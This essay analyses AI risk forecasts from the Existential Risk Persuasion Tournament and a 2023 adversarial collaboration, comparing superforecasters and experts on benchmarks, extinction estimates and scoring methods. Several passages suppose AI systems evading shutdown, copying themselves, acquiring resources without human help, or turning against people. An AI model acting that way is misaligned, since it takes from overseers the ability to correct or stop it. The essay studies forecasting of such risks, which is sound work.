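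For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Superintelligence should be able to do these things too, so success would not favour Erdil over Kokotajlo, but failure would count against both. Erdil's prediction about games is also close to one of Patel's measures of general progress, although beating a game after long practice would be less impressive than mastering it quickly.

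## AI risk forecasts and the short-run record

Someone who underestimated how fast AI would improve may also have underestimated how dangerous it will be, but the second mistake doesn't necessarily follow from the first. The best evidence on this relationship comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered short-run questions, some of which have since resolved, and also estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100.

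### The tournament's risk estimates

About half of the participants were superforecasters, who had good records on questions up to two years ahead. The rest were experts from universities, research labs and think tanks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated again before submitting new forecasts. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others.

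The table gives each group's median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The figures for AI come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In the AI figures, "experts" means AI experts.

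| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Four months of discussion hardly moved either side.

Neither group was a random sample. Commenters on the announcement noted that 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange-sounding risks.

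The figures may also be far off. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a survey in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put, and were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and probably less susceptible to this effect, but nobody knows by how much. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events.

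CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* objects to relying on a single probability, because uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness. Suppose someone knows that one side of a die has a star and two sides don't, but can't see the other three. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 3% doesn't show how wide the equivalent range would be.

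### What happened to the short-run forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported the scores that September. For the AI questions, the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome. The first three rows cover language models' performance on competition mathematics, multiple-choice exams and reading comprehension.

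| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four ratios between the groups' probabilities multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts. But all four results reflect the same surprise, how quickly language models improved. If the groups' errors on these questions had a correlation of 0.8, the four results would count as about 1.2 independent ones under the formula for correlated misses, and the ratio would fall to about 3.4 to 1.

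Superforecasters had also underestimated progress on benchmarks in an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, according to Sarma and colleagues. AI experts did too, but by the second year they had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. A wrong view of the trend would explain their repeated underestimates better than bad luck would.

Forecasters made the opposite error on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields,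 which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have placed at about the third percentile of tournament participants. But individual participants did not beat two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The baselines did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

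The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Weak evidence suggests that it also beat the no-change baseline, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. This record shows little skill, and the chance of human extinction is harder to estimate than short-run quantities such as the price of hydrogen.

### Accuracy and views on risk

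One reason for holding the tournament was to find out whether people who forecast the near future well have distinctive views about long-run risk. So far, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks are all close to zero, and none is statistically significant.

This test could easily have missed a real correlation. Suppose skill and risk estimates have a correlation of 0.4 among forecasters of all abilities. Tournament participants were all fairly capable, and if their skill varied half as much as in that wider group, the correlation among them would be about 0.21. Their scores also depended on luck, since there were only 38 questions and some were closely related. If luck caused 70% of the variation in scores, the measured correlation would fall to about 0.12. With 169 people, a correlation must be about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the test would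 miss this one about two times in three.

Such a comparison also misses errors that all the forecasters share. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the participants' forecasts of yearly growth in AI spending. Superforecasters expected about 6% to 11% and experts about 6% to 20%, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. When nearly everyone is wrong in the same direction, ranking them can't show whether the error also affected their risk estimates.

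An overall score is also weak because it combines AI with bioweapons and carbon capture. A forecaster who expected rapid technological change everywhere would have gained on the AI questions and lost on the climate ones, and would look average even if their view of AI was unusually good.

There may also have been little to find. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed much more about near-term AI results than about AI risk. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the people most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. If worried and unworried people expect the same benchmark scores, the scores can't be evidence for either side.

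Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when embarrassing feedback is far in the future. That may be right, but another, more charitable explanation could be that the worried participants expect the danger to come from AI much more capable than anything the short-run questions covered.

One commenter on the tournament's announcement noticed that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the platform Metaculus, both of which had done very well in a separate contest, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that these were a few cases someone had happened to notice.

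### From underestimated progress to underestimated risk

Many people think superforecasters should raise their estimates of AI risk because they were wrong about AI progress. The argument needs four premises.

1. Superforecasters gave the actual results low probabilities because they expected AI to improve too slowly.
2. Someone who made that mistake should now expect very powerful AI to arrive sooner.
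3. The sooner very powerful AI arrives, the more likely it is to cause a catastrophe by 2100.
4. Nothing else that has happened since 2022 justifies an equally large reduction.

The first premise has good support, especially since the same error appeared in Steinhardt's experiment. The second is reasonable, though weaker for anyone who thinks benchmark scores exaggerate how useful AI is. Most of the disagreement is about the third, and a follow-up to the tournament shows why. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI risk and 11 who thought the risk very low, nine of whom were superforecasters.

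By the end, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave it 20%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Yet the sceptics thought it 90% likely, and the worried group 88% likely, that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100. If a sceptic became certain that such AI was coming and kept their other beliefs the same, their estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

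Sceptics mostly gave other reasons for their low estimates. They argued that many separate things would have to go wrong, that AI may never want to harm people, that society would respond to early signs of danger, and that killing everyone is very hard. In a hypothetical example, powerful AI has a 90% chance of arriving. If it does, there is a 10% chance that it turns against people, then a 10% chance that society fails to stop it, and then a 10% chance that the result is an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a 0.09% chance of existential catastrophe.

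Faster progress matters much more if it also makes the later steps more likely. If it leaves society so little time that the chance of failing to stop AI doubles, the whole estimate doubles. If it doubles the chance of each of the three later steps, the estimate becomes eight times as large. People who are worried about AI tend to think speed has such effects, because researchers would have less time to learn how to control AI.

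But fast AI progress can also prompt governments and the public to respond. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously. One went from 60% to 30% partly for that reason. The project took place just after the release of GPT-4, whose capabilities had impressed people.

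The sceptics' answers about the more distant future strengthen the case for raising their estimates. They gave a 30% chance that AI will have at least one of several severe effects, such as halving the human population, within a thousand years. The worried group gave 40%. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045. Many sceptics therefore agree that AI is dangerous but expect the danger to come later.

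If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2 percentage points would fall before 2100. If faster progress moved half of the 30% into this century, 15 points would. The 30% includes outcomes much less severe than extinction, so these figures can't be compared directly with 0.12%. Still, a sceptic whose low estimate depends mainly on expecting AI progress to take centuries should raise it a good deal after seeing progress much faster than expected.

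The sceptics themselves didn't expect to react that way. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely AI was to solve novel mathematics problems by 2030, and how their risk estimates would change if it did. The median sceptic's risk estimate would be 0.12% if AI solved them and 0.10% if it didn't. The sceptics put the chance of AI solving them at 20%, and the worried group put it at 10%. If the recent proofs meet the terms of that question, the sceptics' forecast of the largest surprise in AI so far was better than the worried group's.

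People outside both groups can argue instead that the superforecasters' poor record on AI is a reason to trust them less. A reader who gives equal weight to the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI gets an average of about 1.7%. Giving the experts 3.4 times as much weight as the superforecasters would raise the average to 2.4%. The benchmark results justify at most that increase for this reader, and they justify all of it only if being right about test scores carries over fully to being right about extinction. The near-zero correlations don't support that assumption.

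The tournament's results came out in 2023. Scott Alexander, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, asked in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* whether such results should lead people to lower their estimates. Anyone who lowered theirs because superforecasters have good records should now reverse part of that change. Similarly, forecasters who expected too much from hydrogen and carbon capture have some reason to raise their estimates of climate risk.

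### Why quiet years say so little

Nobody can test a forecast of a small catastrophic risk by waiting a few years to see whether the catastrophe happens. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 1% and another at 0.1%. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 0.99³, or 97.0%, for the first forecaster and 0.999³, or 99.7%, for the second. Three such years therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 1.03 to 1. It would take about 230 years without a catastrophe to reach a ratio of 8 to 1.

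The ratio is even smaller if the risk begins only when AI passes some level of capability. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that AI had passed that level before the three years began, and no chance that it passed it during them. The ratio is then about 1.01 to 1. If AI had certainly not reached that level, the quiet years are no evidence about the risk beyond it. A worried forecaster can always claim that AI has not reached the level yet, so it helps to specify the level beforehand.

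Even reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe would not settle the disagreement between the two groups in the follow-up. The sceptics gave that outcome a 99.88% chance and the worried group gave it 80%, so it would favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the worried group by more than 160 to 1, but few people, if any, would survive to use that evidence.

Warning signs are more informative than catastrophes because they should be more common. Suppose the worried forecaster gives some lesser incident, such as an AI evading its developers' attempts to shut it down, a 30% chance each year, and the sceptic gives it 3%. Three years without one would favour the sceptic by about 2.7 to 1, and a single incident would favour the worried forecaster by 10 to 1. But this tests only their forecasts of the warning sign, and they may still disagree about how often it leads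 to a catastrophe.

### Searching for questions that would change minds

Rosenberg and colleagues designed the 2023 follow-up to find such signs. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify evidence that would change the views of one or both sides. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. Both groups read background material, argued online and joined moderated video calls. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 ideas for questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030.

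The organisers turned the most promising ideas into conditional forecasts. For each one, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and what their risk estimate would be in that case. The estimate after a "no" follows from the earlier rule about averaging future confidence.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation without human help. One worried participant put the existential risk at 22.9% and the chance of a "yes" at 31.5%. A "yes" would raise this participant's risk estimate to 30.5%, so by the averaging rule a "no" should lower it to 19.4%. A sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.20% to 0.22% after a "yes" and fall to just under 0.20% after a "no".

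Those two people were the median pair of the 121 possible pairs across the groups. A "yes" would increase their disagreement, because the worried participant would move much further than the sceptic, but a "no" is more likely and would reduce it. On average, the answer should narrow their 22.7-point gap by about one percentage point, or about 5%. Answers to several questions together might explain more of the gap, but participants made no forecasts for combinations.

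Some popular indicators seemed almost useless. The median person in each group would not change their risk estimate if US economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI before release. Each group's most informative question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. If leading alignment researchers, who study how to make AI act as intended, halved their own risk estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same.

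Near-term evidence can still matter. If METR found those dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave that finding only a 1% chance. Someone who starts at 0.1% can't consistently expect large increases to be common, because a more than 10% chance of moving to 1% or above would imply a present estimate higher than 0.1%.

The lack of convergence has led to a serious objection to the worried side. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records is a strong sign that the worried side's argument is wrong too. This objection is somewhat weaker now that superforecasters have done so poorly at predicting AI benchmark results. Another commenter thought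 the worried side needs longer arguments because it predicts a break with precedent, whereas a sceptic can point to history.

Other adversarial collaborations often end without agreement too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when researchers who had taken part in them were asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% no and 41% that it was complicated. Many thought they had learned under what conditions each side's theory holds. The AI project similarly showed that much of the dispute is about whether the danger comes in this century or later. It had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is.

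Conditional forecasts have problems too. When the worried group spent about ten minutes considering what would follow if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, their median risk estimate was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a version of the same question, it was 17%, below where they started. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Some may have focused on the deaths themselves, and others on how strongly governments would react.

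People may not update as their own conditional forecasts imply. Members of the worried group often said that new AI policies would change their estimates very little, but several then lowered their estimates because of growing political attention. A participant can also interpret a "yes" answer to a forecasting question to suit their existing view. A skeptic about AI danger may picture a model that barely passes METR's test, while a worried participant may picture one that fights off a government.

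Clear answers to all the 2030 questions would still not settle how far to trust the more accurate group about 2100. A separate tournament question for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1. Neither answer would directly test either group's beliefs about extinction.

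### Scoring forecasts against other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring lets organisers score forecasts before the outcome is known by comparing them with other people's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes randomly assigning highly accurate forecasters to separate teams, with each team predicting the other's median answer. If a forecaster predicts that the other team's median for a risk in 2100 will be 4%, and it is 2%, the organisers can score the two-point error within days.

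If each team expects the other to study the question carefully and report its best guess, the easiest way to predict the other's answer is to study the question carefully too, so the method should encourage honest effort. But if everyone expects everyone else to answer 1% without thinking, 1% is the best answer. Teams that communicate could also agree on a number. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock try to make lazy guessing and collusion impractical through the rules they set.

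They report that in short-run tests, people who predicted other forecasters well also tended to predict events well, but they call the method a "silver standard" and recommend caution. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. If skill at predicting others' views also indicates accuracy on questions about 2100, this result favours the lower estimates. But it may only mean that people with common opinions find it easy to guess what others think.

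Reciprocal scoring can go wrong when a whole group shares an error, as the AI benchmark results show. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. A participant who privately thought the chance was 30%, but knew what the others believed, would have earned the best reciprocal score by answering 2.3%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would also ask for the participant's own forecast, which would record the 30%. The Olympiad forecast could be scored three years later, but scoring a forecast of extinction by 2100 would still mean waiting until 2100.
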